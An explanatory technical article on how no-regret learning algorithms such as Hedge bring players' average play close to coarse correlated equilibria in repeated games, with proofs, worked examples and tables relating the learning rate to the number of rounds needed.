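# How no-regret learning converges to coarse correlated equilibria, and what players must know to set their learning rates

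## Repeated games, regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

A repeated game is a strategic situation that the same players face many times, such as drivers choosing a route every morning or firms setting a price every day. No-regret learning is a way to play such a game without any model of the other players. The player keeps a running total of the loss each action would have caused so far and shifts probability towards the actions with lower totals. Over many rounds, the player does almost as well, on average, as the best single action would have done. This matters in practice because software now makes many decisions of this kind. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives the example of sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads, who all use algorithms.

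When every player learns in this way, their joint behaviour, averaged over the rounds, comes close to a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), a looser condition than Nash equilibrium. How close it comes after a given number of rounds depends on the players' rules, especially the learning rate, which sets how strongly past losses shift a player's probabilities. The best learning rate depends on facts about the future, such as how long the game will last.

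### Games and loss vectors

A finite game has n players, and player i has a finite set Aᵢ of at most d actions. All players choose simultaneously, and the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) gives player i a loss Lᵢ(a) between 0 and 1. Economists usually write payoffs to maximise instead of losses to minimise. Subtracting each payoff from the largest one in the game, then dividing by the gap between the largest and the smallest, converts payoffs to losses in [0,1] and keeps the same equilibria.

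A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. In round t, player i draws an action from a mixed strategy xᵢᵗ, and the others draw independently from theirs. After the round the player sees a loss vector, with one entry for each action b in Aᵢ:

ℓᵢᵗ(b) = E[Lᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)]

Here a₋ᵢ denotes the actions of all players except i, and the expectation is over their mixed strategies in that round. Player i's expected loss is the dot product xᵢᵗ · ℓᵢᵗ, the average of the entries of ℓᵢᵗ weighted by the player's probabilities.

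Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a player's loss is 1 for losing a round, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for a win. If the opponent mixes evenly between rock and paper, the player's loss vector for (rock, paper, scissors) is (3/4, 1/4, 1/2). The player learns all three numbers, including those for the actions not played, but does not need to know the opponent's losses. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, call this the full information model and contrast it with the partial information or "bandit" model, in which the player learns only the loss of the action played.

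### External regret

External regret is the player's total expected loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight:

Rᵢ(T) = Σₜ xᵢᵗ · ℓᵢᵗ − min_b Σₜ ℓᵢᵗ(b)

The sums run over rounds 1 to T. An algorithm is no-regret if Rᵢ(T)/T goes to zero for every sequence of loss vectors, even if an adversary picks each vector after seeing the player's current mixed strategy. Regret can be negative, since a player who changes actions at the right moments may beat every fixed action.

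Regret compares the player with the best fixed action because the best sequence of actions, which can change every round, is too strong a standard for any algorithm to meet. Blum and Mansour show this with an adversary that gives loss 0 to the action the player is currently least likely to choose and loss 1 to all the others. With d actions, the player loses at least 1 − 1/d per round while the best sequence loses nothing, so regret against that sequence grows in proportion to T for every algorithm.

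The definition also evaluates action b against the moves that the other players actually made, although they might have reacted to b by moving differently. Low regret therefore does not mean that a player has found the best long-run strategy against opponents who respond. A firm with no regret about its daily prices might still have earned more with a pricing strategy that led its rival to keep prices high.

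### Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Suppose a mediator draws a joint action a from a distribution σ that every player knows, then privately tells each player i only their own action, aᵢ. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when everyone else obeys. Notions of equilibrium differ in when a player must choose a deviation and what the player has been told by then.

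In a correlated equilibrium, the concept that goes back to Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, player i hears the recommendation first and chooses afterwards. A deviation is thus any function φ from recommended actions to played actions ("when I hear left, I play right; otherwise I obey"), and the requirement is that for every player i and every φ,

E[Lᵢ(a)] ≤ E[Lᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ)], with a drawn from σ.

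In a coarse correlated equilibrium, player i must decide before hearing anything. The choice is between obeying whatever message comes and committing to one fixed action b, so that for every player i and every b,

E[Lᵢ(a)] ≤ E[Lᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)], with a drawn from σ.

A Nash equilibrium is a σ that meets these conditions with independent draws for each player. A player's own recommendation then reveals nothing about the others' moves, so it doesn't matter whether a deviator chooses before or after seeing it. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a correlated equilibrium. Every correlated equilibrium is also a CCE, because "always play b" is one of the functions φ.

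Learning for a finite time reaches a CCE only approximately. An ε-CCE is a distribution from which no player gains more than ε by committing beforehand to a fixed action:

E[Lᵢ(a)] ≤ E[Lᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)] + ε, for every player i and every action b.

When losses lie in [0,1], an ε of 0.01 means that no player can lower their expected loss by more than 1% of the loss range by committing to a fixed action. Every distribution is trivially a 1-CCE. The players' joint play, averaged over the T rounds, is an ε-CCE with ε equal to the largest average regret Rᵢ(T)/T among the players.

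A traffic light is the standard example of useful correlation. When two drivers meet at a crossing, it shows "go" to one and "stop" to the other with equal probability. Barakat (2025), in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, uses payoffs of 1 for driving through alone, 0 for stopping and −5 for a crash, which become losses of 0, 1/6 and 1. A driver who sees "stop" knows that the other is going, so the loss is 1/6 from obeying and 1 from driving on. A driver who sees "go" can only lose by stopping. The light is therefore a correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, since independent drivers who each go half the time would sometimes crash. It must also be a CCE, and the average losses confirm this: 1/12 for obeying, 1/6 for always stopping and 1/2 for always going. Barakat's notes give the payoff of always going as 0.5, which leaves out the crashes. The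 correct payoff is −2, but the light is a CCE with either figure.

One reason to settle for the weaker notions is that they can be computed efficiently. Each CCE condition is a linear inequality in the probabilities σ(a), and there are at most nd of them, so a linear program finds a CCE in time polynomial in the size of the loss table. Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, as Barakat recounts, which places it among the hardest problems in a class with no known efficient general method. Hartline argues that if algorithms cannot find Nash equilibria in reasonable time, neither can people or markets.

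### A coarse correlated equilibrium that is not a correlated equilibrium

Hartline separates the concepts with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which ties hurt both players badly. A win pays 1, a defeat −1 and a tie −6. Rescaled, a win costs 0, a defeat 2/7 and a tie 1. The table gives the loss of the player who picks the row:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 1 | 2/7 | 0 |
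| **Paper** | 0 | 1 | 2/7 |
| **Scissors** | 2/7 | 0 | 1 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players mix evenly over the three symbols. They tie a third of the time, and each has an expected loss of 3/7. A mediator can reduce this loss by drawing evenly from the six outcomes that are not ties and telling each player only their own symbol. A player who is told "paper" then knows that the opponent is equally likely to have been told rock or scissors. Against that mixture, paper has an expected loss of 1/7, compared with 1/2 for rock and 9/14 for scissors, so the player does best by playing paper. By symmetry, the same holds for the other two symbols, so this distribution is a correlated equilibrium with an expected loss of 1/7 for each player.

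Now let the mediator draw evenly from just two outcomes, (scissors, paper) and (paper, scissors). Each player wins half the time and loses half the time, for an expected payoff of 0 and an expected loss of 1/7. A player who commits to a fixed symbol in advance faces an opponent who shows paper or scissors equally often:

- Rock loses to paper and beats scissors. The payoff is (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 and the loss 1/7.
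- Paper ties with paper and loses to scissors. The payoff is (−6 − 1)/2 = −7/2 and the loss 9/14.
- Scissors beats paper and ties with scissors. The payoff is (1 − 6)/2 = −5/2 and the loss 1/2.

Committing to a fixed action before hearing the recommendation is never better than obeying it, so the distribution is a CCE. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears the recommendation first can gain by deviating. A player who hears "paper" knows that the opponent has scissors, so switching to rock turns a certain defeat into a certain win. Playing rock on hearing "paper" and obeying otherwise lowers the expected loss from 1/7 to 0.

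Committing to rock exactly breaks even here, which may make the example look like a borderline case. An older one has slack to spare. Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, first proposed the commitment that defines a CCE, and Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a fifty-year retrospective that borrows Aumann's title, work through a game of theirs. In sevenths, with the row player's loss first, it reads:

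| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 4 | 6, 6 | 3, 6 |
| **Middle** | 6, 3 | 0, 5 | 7, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 6 | 7, 7 | 5, 0 |

The only correlated equilibrium is (top, left), where each player's loss is 4/7. If the outcome is drawn uniformly from the three diagonal outcomes, each player's expected loss is only 3/7. A player who deviates to the best fixed action has an expected loss of 13/21, so this uniform distribution is a CCE with a margin of 4/21. Under it, the row player plays bottom a third of the time, even though top is better in every column. A CCE can leave both players better off than any correlated equilibrium, but it can also include actions that no player would take after hearing the recommendation.

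Both examples need a third action, because correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide when every player has only two. With two actions, a player who disobeys one message and obeys the other always plays the same action.

Hartline also states that the three notions coincide in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. This is true of the expected losses, and each player's own mixture in a CCE is a Nash strategy, but the joint distributions can differ. For example, suppose a mediator in ordinary rock-paper-scissors tells both players to play the same symbol, chosen uniformly at random. This is a CCE because a player who switched to any fixed symbol would win as often as they lost, which is no better on average than always tying. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play rock would do better by playing paper.

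Whether players can reasonably be asked to commit before seeing the message depends on the setting. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026) use CCEs to model players who can hand over their decisions to an intermediary, such as a platform or a cartel, that cannot punish those who decline. Learning involves no mediator or commitment, but CCEs are still relevant because external regret, like the CCE condition, compares what the player did with one fixed action.

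### Where the ideas came from

The statistician James Hannan published the first no-regret strategies in 1957. His player responds to the record of the opponent's past moves, with some smoothing so that small changes in the record do not cause abrupt switches. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) suggest in *A Conversation with James Hannan* that cryptic writing and notation kept the results obscure until researchers in online learning rediscovered them in the 1990s.

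The equilibrium concepts have a separate history. In 1974, Aumann mainly wanted to study players who base their choices on events, such as horse races or elections, whose probabilities they may judge differently. Correlated equilibrium came out of that work. Moulin and Vial extended Aumann's scheme to find out when correlation can improve on a Nash equilibrium. Their extension was called "weak correlated equilibrium" for a time. Game theorists studying regret arrived at the same object independently and called it the Hannan set. Forges and Ray trace the name "coarse correlated equilibrium" to a 2004 book by Peyton Young.

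### The Hedge rule

Most explicit error bounds for CCE start from Hedge, a simple algorithm that Freund and Schapire (1997) introduced in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. They illustrated it with a gambler who splits each wager among several friends according to how well their bets have done. Hedge generalises Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm from predicting yes-or-no outcomes to arbitrary losses in [0,1].

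Write Cᵢᵗ(b) for the total loss of action b in the rounds before t. Hedge plays b with probability

xᵢᵗ(b) = exp(−η Cᵢᵗ(b)) / Σ_c exp(−η Cᵢᵗ(c)),

where c runs over all of the player's actions and η > 0 is the learning rate. Equivalently, every action starts with weight 1, each round multiplies the weight of b by exp(−η ℓᵢᵗ(b)), and the probabilities are the weights divided by their sum. Freund and Schapire write β for exp(−η).

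The randomness is essential. If a player follows any deterministic rule, including always playing the action with the lowest total loss so far, an adversary can assign loss 1 to the chosen action and 0 to the others in every round. The player then incurs a total loss of T, while some action has a total loss of at most T/d.

Suppose a player has two actions, left and right, and plays two rounds with η = ln 2, so that each unit of loss halves an action's weight. In round 1 the weights are (1, 1) and the probabilities are (1/2, 1/2). If the loss vector is (1, 0), the player's expected loss is 1/2 and the weights become (1/2, 1). In round 2 the player goes left with probability 1/3 and right with probability 2/3. If the loss vector is now (0, 1), the expected loss is 2/3 and the weights become equal again. The player's total expected loss is 7/6, and each fixed action would have lost 1, so the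 regret is 1/6.

A more cautious player with η = 0.1 would have moved only to probabilities of about 0.475 and 0.525 after round 1, and would have had a regret of 0.025 after round 2. If round 2 had instead repeated the loss vector (1, 0), Right would have lost nothing over the two rounds, and regret would have been 0.975 for the cautious player and 0.833 for the faster learner. The better η therefore depends on the round 2 losses, which arrive after both players have fixed their learning rates.

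## Why the average of no-regret play is an approximate equilibrium

A badly chosen learning rate leaves a player with more regret. The players' regrets determine exactly how far their average behaviour is from a coarse correlated equilibrium, whichever learning rules they used.

### The theorem and its proof

Let σᵗ be the joint strategy of round t, meaning the distribution over joint actions that results when every player i draws independently from xᵢᵗ. Let σ̄ be the average of σ¹, …, σᵀ. To draw a joint action from σ̄, pick one of the T rounds at random, each with probability 1/T, then draw every player's action from the strategy they used in that round. The theorem is that σ̄ is an ε-CCE with

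ε = maxᵢ Rᵢ(T)/T.

The proof compares player i's expected loss under σ̄ with the loss from committing to a fixed action b.

1. Because σ̄ picks every round with equal probability, player i's expected loss under σ̄ is the average of the expected losses in the T rounds.
2. Within a round the players draw independently, so player i's expected loss in round t is xᵢᵗ · ℓᵢᵗ. Hence E[Lᵢ(a)] = (1/T) Σₜ xᵢᵗ · ℓᵢᵗ, with a drawn from σ̄.
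3. If player i commits to b while the others follow the draw, the expected loss in round t is ℓᵢᵗ(b), by the definition of the loss vector. Hence E[Lᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)] = (1/T) Σₜ ℓᵢᵗ(b).
4. Subtracting, the player's gain from committing to b is (1/T) (Σₜ xᵢᵗ · ℓᵢᵗ − Σₜ ℓᵢᵗ(b)).
5. This gain is largest for the action with the lowest total loss, and for that action it equals Rᵢ(T)/T.
6. No player can therefore gain more than the largest of the values Rᵢ(T)/T, which is ε.

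Every step before the last is an equality, and in the last step the player with the most regret attains the bound, so ε cannot be smaller. Ha (2026) therefore states the result as an identity in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*. If every player's regret is negative, ε is also negative, and each player would do strictly worse by committing to any fixed action.

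The proof does not refer to how the players chose their strategies. One player could run Hedge while another runs Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching, which plays each action with probability proportional to its regret so far, ignoring actions with negative regret. A third could choose by hand. Players using the same rule may also set different learning rates. The proof requires only that the game stays the same across rounds and that the players draw independently within each round.

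If all players use no-regret algorithms, ε goes to zero as T grows, because each algorithm's guarantee also holds for the loss vectors that the other players produce.

Each player's incentive to deviate depends only on that player's own regret. If one player has an average regret of 0.2 and the other 0.01, σ̄ is only a 0.2-CCE, but the second player could gain at most 0.01 by committing to a fixed action.

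In the lecture notes *Correlated Equilibria*, Kesselheim (2018) asks who the mediator is supposed to be when players act independently. In σ̄, the randomly chosen round number serves as the mediator, and no one has to draw it during play. The players' actions are correlated across the whole record because their strategies in each round respond to the same history.

### Average play, average strategies and current strategies

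The theorem concerns the average of the joint strategies, which can differ greatly from the combination of each player's average strategy. Suppose that the two drivers from the traffic-light example meet at the crossing every day and take turns: on odd days the first driver goes and the second stops, and on even days they swap. After an even number of days, the two averages are:

| Joint action | Average of joint strategies | Product of average strategies |
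|---|---|---|
| First goes, second stops | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| First stops, second goes | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Both stop | 0 | 1/4 |
| Both go (crash) | 0 | 1/4 |

The average of the joint strategies is the traffic light's distribution. Obeying the light gives each driver an expected loss 1/12 lower than always stopping, the best fixed action, so each driver's average regret is −1/12. Averaging each driver's strategy separately loses the turn-taking that kept them safe. Under the product of these averages, each driver goes half the time, independently of the other, and has an expected loss of 1/3, which either driver could halve by always stopping.

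σ̄ can approach equilibrium while the players' current strategies keep changing. In *On No-Regret Learning, Fictitious Play, and Nash Equilibrium*, Jafari, Greenwald and colleagues simulated two regret-matching players in matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. The players' probabilities cycled, roughly 50 rounds out of step with each other, but the overall frequencies of heads and tails approached one half, with swings of 0.02 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0075 after 10,000.

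Even σ̄ need not converge, since the theorem guarantees only that it gets close to the set of CCEs, and it may keep moving within that set. Jafari and colleagues saw this in Lloyd Shapley's three-action game, a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose when they tie. Regret matching produced cycles whose length grew exponentially, so each new cycle was long enough to shift the average of all earlier play, and the frequencies never converged. In the same game, a version of Hedge that restarted in ever longer phases, with a lower learning rate each time, converged to the Nash equilibrium.

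### Sampled actions

An outside observer usually sees the players' actions but not the probabilities behind them. Let σ̂ be the distribution that puts weight 1/T on each of the joint actions a¹, …, aᵀ that were played. As Kesselheim points out, the argument above also works for a list of actions. If no player could have saved more than εT in total by playing one fixed action throughout, then σ̂ is an ε-CCE. But because the players draw their actions at random, a player may have been able to save more than Rᵢ(T).

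To bound the difference, fix a player i and an action b. In round t, the player would have saved Lᵢ(aᵗ) − Lᵢ(b, a₋ᵢᵗ) by playing b, an amount between −1 and 1. Its expected value, given everything that happened before, is xᵢᵗ · ℓᵢᵗ − ℓᵢᵗ(b). The errors therefore average zero, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits their sum even though each round depends on earlier ones. The probability that the sum exceeds s is at most exp(−s²/(2T)). There are at most nd combinations of player and action, so with probability at least 1 − δ, σ̂ is an ε-CCE with

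ε = maxᵢ Rᵢ(T)/T + √(2 ln(nd/δ)/T).

*Efficient Decentralized Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Coarse Correlated Equilibrium* (2021) applies the same inequality to games with several moves. The sampling term also matches a result in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application* (2013). If more than (2/ε²) ln(nd/δ) independent draws are taken from a fixed equilibrium, their empirical distribution is an ε-CCE with probability above 1 − δ.

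With two players, three actions each and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is about 0.031 after 10,000 rounds and 0.0031 after a million. If δ shrinks as 1/T², the failure probabilities have a finite sum over all T, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the bound fails for only finitely many T with probability 1. The record of actual play therefore also approaches the set of CCEs if every player's average regret goes to zero.

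If players see only the actions that others took, they can update with the loss vector Lᵢ(b, a₋ᵢᵗ) instead of its expected value. The no-regret guarantee still applies because it holds for every sequence of loss vectors. The only remaining randomness is in the player's own draw, so the sampling term falls to √(ln(n/δ)/(2T)), or about 0.014 after 10,000 rounds in the same example.

Kesselheim also proves a version for random play in which ε is the expected regret divided by T, with no sampling term. Its distribution averages over all the ways the T rounds might have gone, so it does not bound the error in the record of a single run.

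Sampling errors usually shrink only in proportion to 1/√T, however good the learning rules are. The faster rates that some rules achieve in self-play therefore apply to σ̄, and the record of sampled actions generally converges more slowly.

### Two-player zero-sum games

In two-player zero-sum games, a CCE is as useful as a Nash equilibrium for finding good strategies. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023) shows that if σ is an ε-CCE of such a game, the players can form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium by each independently playing their actions with the overall frequencies those actions have under σ. Neither player can then gain more than 2ε by deviating.

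With losses in [0,1], zero-sum means that L₁ + L₂ = 1. Let s₁ and s₂ be the players' overall frequencies under σ, and let v be player 1's expected loss. A player who commits to a fixed action faces the opponent's overall frequencies, so the ε-CCE conditions for the two players are

v ≤ L₁(b, s₂) + ε for every action b of player 1,

1 − v ≤ 1 − L₁(s₁, c) + ε for every action c of player 2.

The second condition rearranges to L₁(s₁, c) ≤ v + ε. Averaging over c with the weights in s₂ gives L₁(s₁, s₂) ≤ v + ε, and the first condition then gives

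L₁(s₁, s₂) ≤ L₁(b, s₂) + 2ε.

Player 1 can thus gain at most 2ε by deviating from s₁, and the same argument with the roles reversed covers player 2.

Using each player's own regret gives a tighter bound. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, note that in a zero-sum game, the most each player could gain by deviating from the average strategies, added across the two players, equals the sum of their average regrets. If one player has an average regret of 0.03 and the other −0.01, neither can gain more than 0.02. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, trace many game-solving methods to this connection between regret and equilibrium, including those behind breakthroughs in large games with hidden information.

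The argument depends on replacing L₂ with 1 − L₁, which is impossible when both players can lose at once. At the crossing, both drivers have negative regret, yet each could gain 1/6 by deviating from the product of their average strategies. A third player causes another problem, because a deviator then faces two opponents whose actions may be correlated.

Some games that are not zero-sum also have CCEs close to Nash equilibria. Monnot and Piliouras, in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*, study congestion games, in which many agents choose routes and each road gets slower as more of them use it. As each agent's share of the traffic shrinks, every CCE puts almost all its probability on outcomes where only a small fraction of agents could save much time by changing route.

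### Equilibria made of dominated actions

In general games, a CCE can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. An action is strictly dominated if some other action has a lower loss whatever the other players do. Moulin and Vial's example in the previous section had a CCE that used a dominated action a third of the time. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk constructed a game with a CCE in which both players use only dominated actions. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) gives a version with the following losses for the row player, rescaled here to [0,1]. The game is symmetric, so the column player's losses follow the same pattern.

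| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| **B** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The players want to coordinate, either by both choosing from A and B or by both choosing from C and D. B always incurs a loss 1/4 higher than A, as D does relative to C, so B and D are strictly dominated.

Now suppose the players choose (B, B) half the time and (D, D) the other half. Each has an expected loss of 1/4. A player who committed to A would avoid the extra loss but fail to coordinate whenever the opponent plays D, for an expected loss of (0 + 3/4)/2 = 3/8. Committing to C also gives an expected loss of 3/8, and committing to B or D gives 5/8. The distribution is therefore a CCE, with a margin of 1/8. Players who alternate between (B, B) and (D, D) have negative regret after every round from the fourth on, although each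 could lower their loss to zero by playing A in place of B and C in place of D.

External regret cannot detect this mistake, because it compares the player only with fixed actions, all of which give up the benefits of coordination.

### Every CCE is the average of some no-regret play

No-regret learners can end up at such equilibria. Monnot and Piliouras prove that for every CCE there are no-regret rules, one for each player, whose average play converges to it.

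The construction starts from a CCE whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/K for a whole number K. Other CCEs can be approximated by ones of this form. The players repeatedly play through a list of K joint actions, in which each joint action appears as often as the CCE requires. If any player departs from the list, the others switch permanently to an ordinary no-regret algorithm. While everyone follows the list, each complete pass adds no regret, by the definition of a CCE, and an unfinished pass adds less than K. After a departure, the ordinary algorithm keeps regret low. Each player's rule is therefore no-regret against any opponents, and when all players use these rules, their average play converges to the chosen CCE.

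In the dominated example, the list has only two entries, (B, B) and (D, D). *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) extends the idea to stronger kinds of regret in a pricing game between two firms. For each class of deviations it considers, every equilibrium with respect to those deviations is the long-run average of play under some pair of learning rules that have no regret with respect to the same deviations.

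These rules are artificial, since the players must share a list before they start. But they show that an analyst who knows only that every player has vanishing regret cannot rule out any CCE.

The best and worst outcomes of no-regret play are therefore the best and worst CCEs. Monnot and Piliouras compare these with Nash equilibria by total loss across players. In games with two players and two actions each, the worst CCE can have up to twice the total loss of the worst Nash equilibrium. The best CCE can have a total loss arbitrarily close to two-thirds that of the best Nash equilibrium, and they conjecture that it can never be lower. With a third action for either player, both ratios are unbounded. But large gaps seem to be rare. In ten million randomly generated two-by-two games, the best CCE usually had the same total loss as the best Nash equilibrium.

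### Particular algorithms may reach fewer equilibria

The converse does not hold for every individual algorithm. Hedge, for example, cannot keep playing B in the dominated example, because B loses exactly 1/4 more than A in every round, whatever the opponent does. Under Hedge, the probability of B divided by that of A is therefore exp(−η(t − 1)/4) in round t. With η = 0.1, this ratio is below 1% after 200 rounds. The same holds for D and C. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that regret matching and a family of related rules also abandon strictly dominated actions in two-player games.

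Boone and Mertikopoulos make a more general prediction for regularised learning, a class of algorithms that includes Hedge. They consider sets of joint actions formed by allowing each player some of their actions. Such a set is closed under better replies if any player who switches to an action outside it does strictly worse whenever the others play within it. They show that, under Hedge and similar rules, these are exactly the sets that attract play from nearby starting points and keep it close. The smallest such sets contain no dominated actions. The result describes the players' current strategies, which σ̄ does not determine, but play may still cycle within a set.

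Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games*, warn that a slight change in tuning can turn converging play into cycles or divergence. A prediction based on a particular algorithm may therefore hold only for some learning rates.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each bidder knows their own value for the item but only the probability distribution of the others' values. In simulations, gradient-based learners reliably end up close to the Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which each bid is the best response on average given the bidder's own value. The CCE theorem does not explain this. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) points out that CCEs are guaranteed to be close to that equilibrium only when the distribution of values is concave (roughly, when low values are more common than high ones).

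*Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on how these learners update their strategies. In projected gradient ascent, a bidder keeps a mixed strategy for each possible value, shifts it in the direction that most increases expected payoff, and then takes the nearest valid probability distribution. Such learners have no regret for a class of deviations that includes exchanging two actions, such as playing A when told B and B when told A, as well as switching to a fixed action. The class does not generally include playing A when told B while still playing A when told A, a deviation that a correlated equilibrium must also withstand.

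Distributions in which no player can gain from a deviation in this wider class are called semicoarse correlated equilibria, and they lie between correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. The dominated example is not a semicoarse correlated equilibrium, because exchanging A with B and C with D would lower a player's loss from 1/4 to 0. Hartline's rock-paper-scissors example in the previous section is not one either, because a player who exchanges rock and paper turns every defeat into a win.

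Bürgermeister and colleagues prove that the average play of projected gradient learners approaches the set of semicoarse equilibria in any finite game with private information, if the learning rates shrink suitably. They also measure how far these equilibria can be from the Bayes–Nash equilibrium in two-bidder auctions. They restrict values and bids to multiples of 1/ξ between 0 and 1, and use a linear program to find the semicoarse equilibrium farthest from the Bayes–Nash bids.

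In one case, high values were more common than low ones and the Bayes–Nash bid was two-thirds of the bidder's value. The largest mean squared distance from that bid fell roughly as 1/(10ξ). With ξ = 20, this means a typical distance of about 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 1.

The evidence that the set shrinks to a single equilibrium is numerical, except where the older CCE results already imply it. The computations became too demanding for grids much finer than ξ = 30, and the set shrank slowly when the values were concentrated near one point. The convergence theorem also assumes that bidders know their exact expected payoffs, but in practice they usually learn from the outcomes of individual auctions.

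## Hedge's regret bound and the number of rounds for a given error

The error ε of average play equals the largest average regret among the players, so any bound on regret gives a number of rounds after which play is close to a CCE. Hedge with learning rate η satisfies

R(T) ≤ ln d/η + ηT/8

for every sequence of T loss vectors with entries in [0,1]. The index i is dropped here because the bound concerns one player at a time.

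### Proof by tracking the total weight

Let Wᵗ be the sum of the player's weights at the start of round t, and let L* be the total loss of the best action over all T rounds. When Hedge's expected loss in a round is large, the total weight drops sharply. But Wᵗ never falls below the weight of the best action, which limits Hedge's total expected loss.

1. Every action starts with weight 1, so W¹ = d.
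2. Round t multiplies the weight of each action b by exp(−η ℓᵗ(b)). The total therefore changes by the factor Σ_b xᵗ(b) exp(−η ℓᵗ(b)), which is the average of exp(−η × loss) under the player's own mixed strategy.
3. Hoeffding's lemma bounds this factor by exp(−η xᵗ · ℓᵗ + η²/8).
4. Multiplying the factors for all T rounds gives W^(T+1) ≤ d · exp(−η Σₜ xᵗ · ℓᵗ + η²T/8).
5. The best action alone has weight exp(−ηL*) at the end, so W^(T+1) ≥ exp(−ηL*).
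6. Combining steps 4 and 5 and taking logarithms gives −ηL* ≤ ln d − η Σₜ xᵗ · ℓᵗ + η²T/8. Dividing by η and rearranging gives the bound.

Step 3 is the only one that needs more than algebra. Let X be the loss of an action drawn from xᵗ. As a function of η, ln E[exp(−ηX)] has value 0 and slope −E[X] at η = 0. Its second derivative is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution, which is at most 1/4 because X lies between 0 and 1. The function therefore exceeds its tangent −ηE[X] by at most (1/4) · η²/2 = η²/8.

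### What the two terms pay for

The term ln d/η accounts for the regret from Hedge's slow start. Suppose that one action never loses and the other d − 1 actions lose 1 in every round. Hedge starts with equal probabilities and shifts probability away from the bad actions over time, and it does so more slowly when η is smaller. With d = 10 and η = 0.1, the regret in this example levels off at about 23.5, while ln d/η is 23.0.

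The term ηT/8 accounts for the regret Hedge incurs by overreacting to recent losses. Suppose there are two actions and the loss vectors alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1). After each odd round, Hedge shifts probability towards the second action, which incurs the next loss, and the even round reverses the shift. Each pair of rounds adds ½ tanh(η/2), or about η/4 for small η, to the regret. With η = 0.1, the regret after 1,000 rounds is 12.49, and ηT/8 is 12.5. Hedge can therefore incur the losses described by both terms, though on different sequences.

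### From a target error to a number of rounds

Raising η shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

η = √(8 ln d/T),

and the bound is then R(T) ≤ √(T ln d/2). If every player has at most d actions and uses this learning rate, σ̄ is an ε-CCE with

ε = √(ln d/(2T)).

Solving for T shows that the players need ln d/(2ε²) rounds to guarantee an error of ε. Substituting this T into the formula for η gives η = 4ε, regardless of the number of actions. The table shows the number of rounds, rounded up.

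| Target error ε | Learning rate η | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 1,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 35 | 116 | 346 | 691 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 139 | 461 | 1,382 | 2,764 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 3,466 | 11,513 | 34,539 | 69,078 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 346,574 | 1,151,293 | 3,453,878 | 6,907,756 |

Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. Going from ten actions to a million only multiplies the rounds by six. The number of rounds does not depend on the number of players, because each player's guarantee holds whatever the others do.

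Textbook figures are often larger. In the slides *Learning and Correlated Equilibria*, Hoefer gives 4 ln d/ε² rounds, eight times as many, or 3,685 for d = 10 and ε = 0.05. Hoefer analyses a variant of Hedge that multiplies each weight by (1 − η) raised to the power of the loss, and bounds ln(1 − η) with a looser inequality than Hoeffding's lemma. Blum and Mansour obtain the same looser regret bound, 2√(T ln d).

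The table applies to σ̄, the average of the mixed strategies. The record of sampled actions also has the sampling error described in the previous section. For two players with ten actions each, the two errors together fall to 0.05 with 95% probability only after about 8,200 rounds, or about 2,400 if the players update on the actions they see instead of on expected losses.

### A learning rate that never changes

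If the players keep η fixed and play on, the guaranteed error after T rounds is

ln d/(ηT) + η/8.

The first part goes to zero as T grows, but the second doesn't depend on T. With d = 10 and η = 0.2, the guarantee is 0.05 after 461 rounds and 0.0275 after 4,610 rounds, and it never falls below 0.025. A learning rate chosen for 46,100 rounds would guarantee 0.005 after that many rounds. If players set η = 4ε to reach an error of ε, their guarantee stays above ε/2 however long they play.

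A better proof could not remove this floor. *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (Syrgkanis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) studies a Hedge player with a fixed learning rate against an opponent who always plays the best response to the player's current mixed strategy. In matching pennies, this opponent produces exactly the alternating losses of the overreaction example, so the player's average regret stays near η/8 however many rounds are played.

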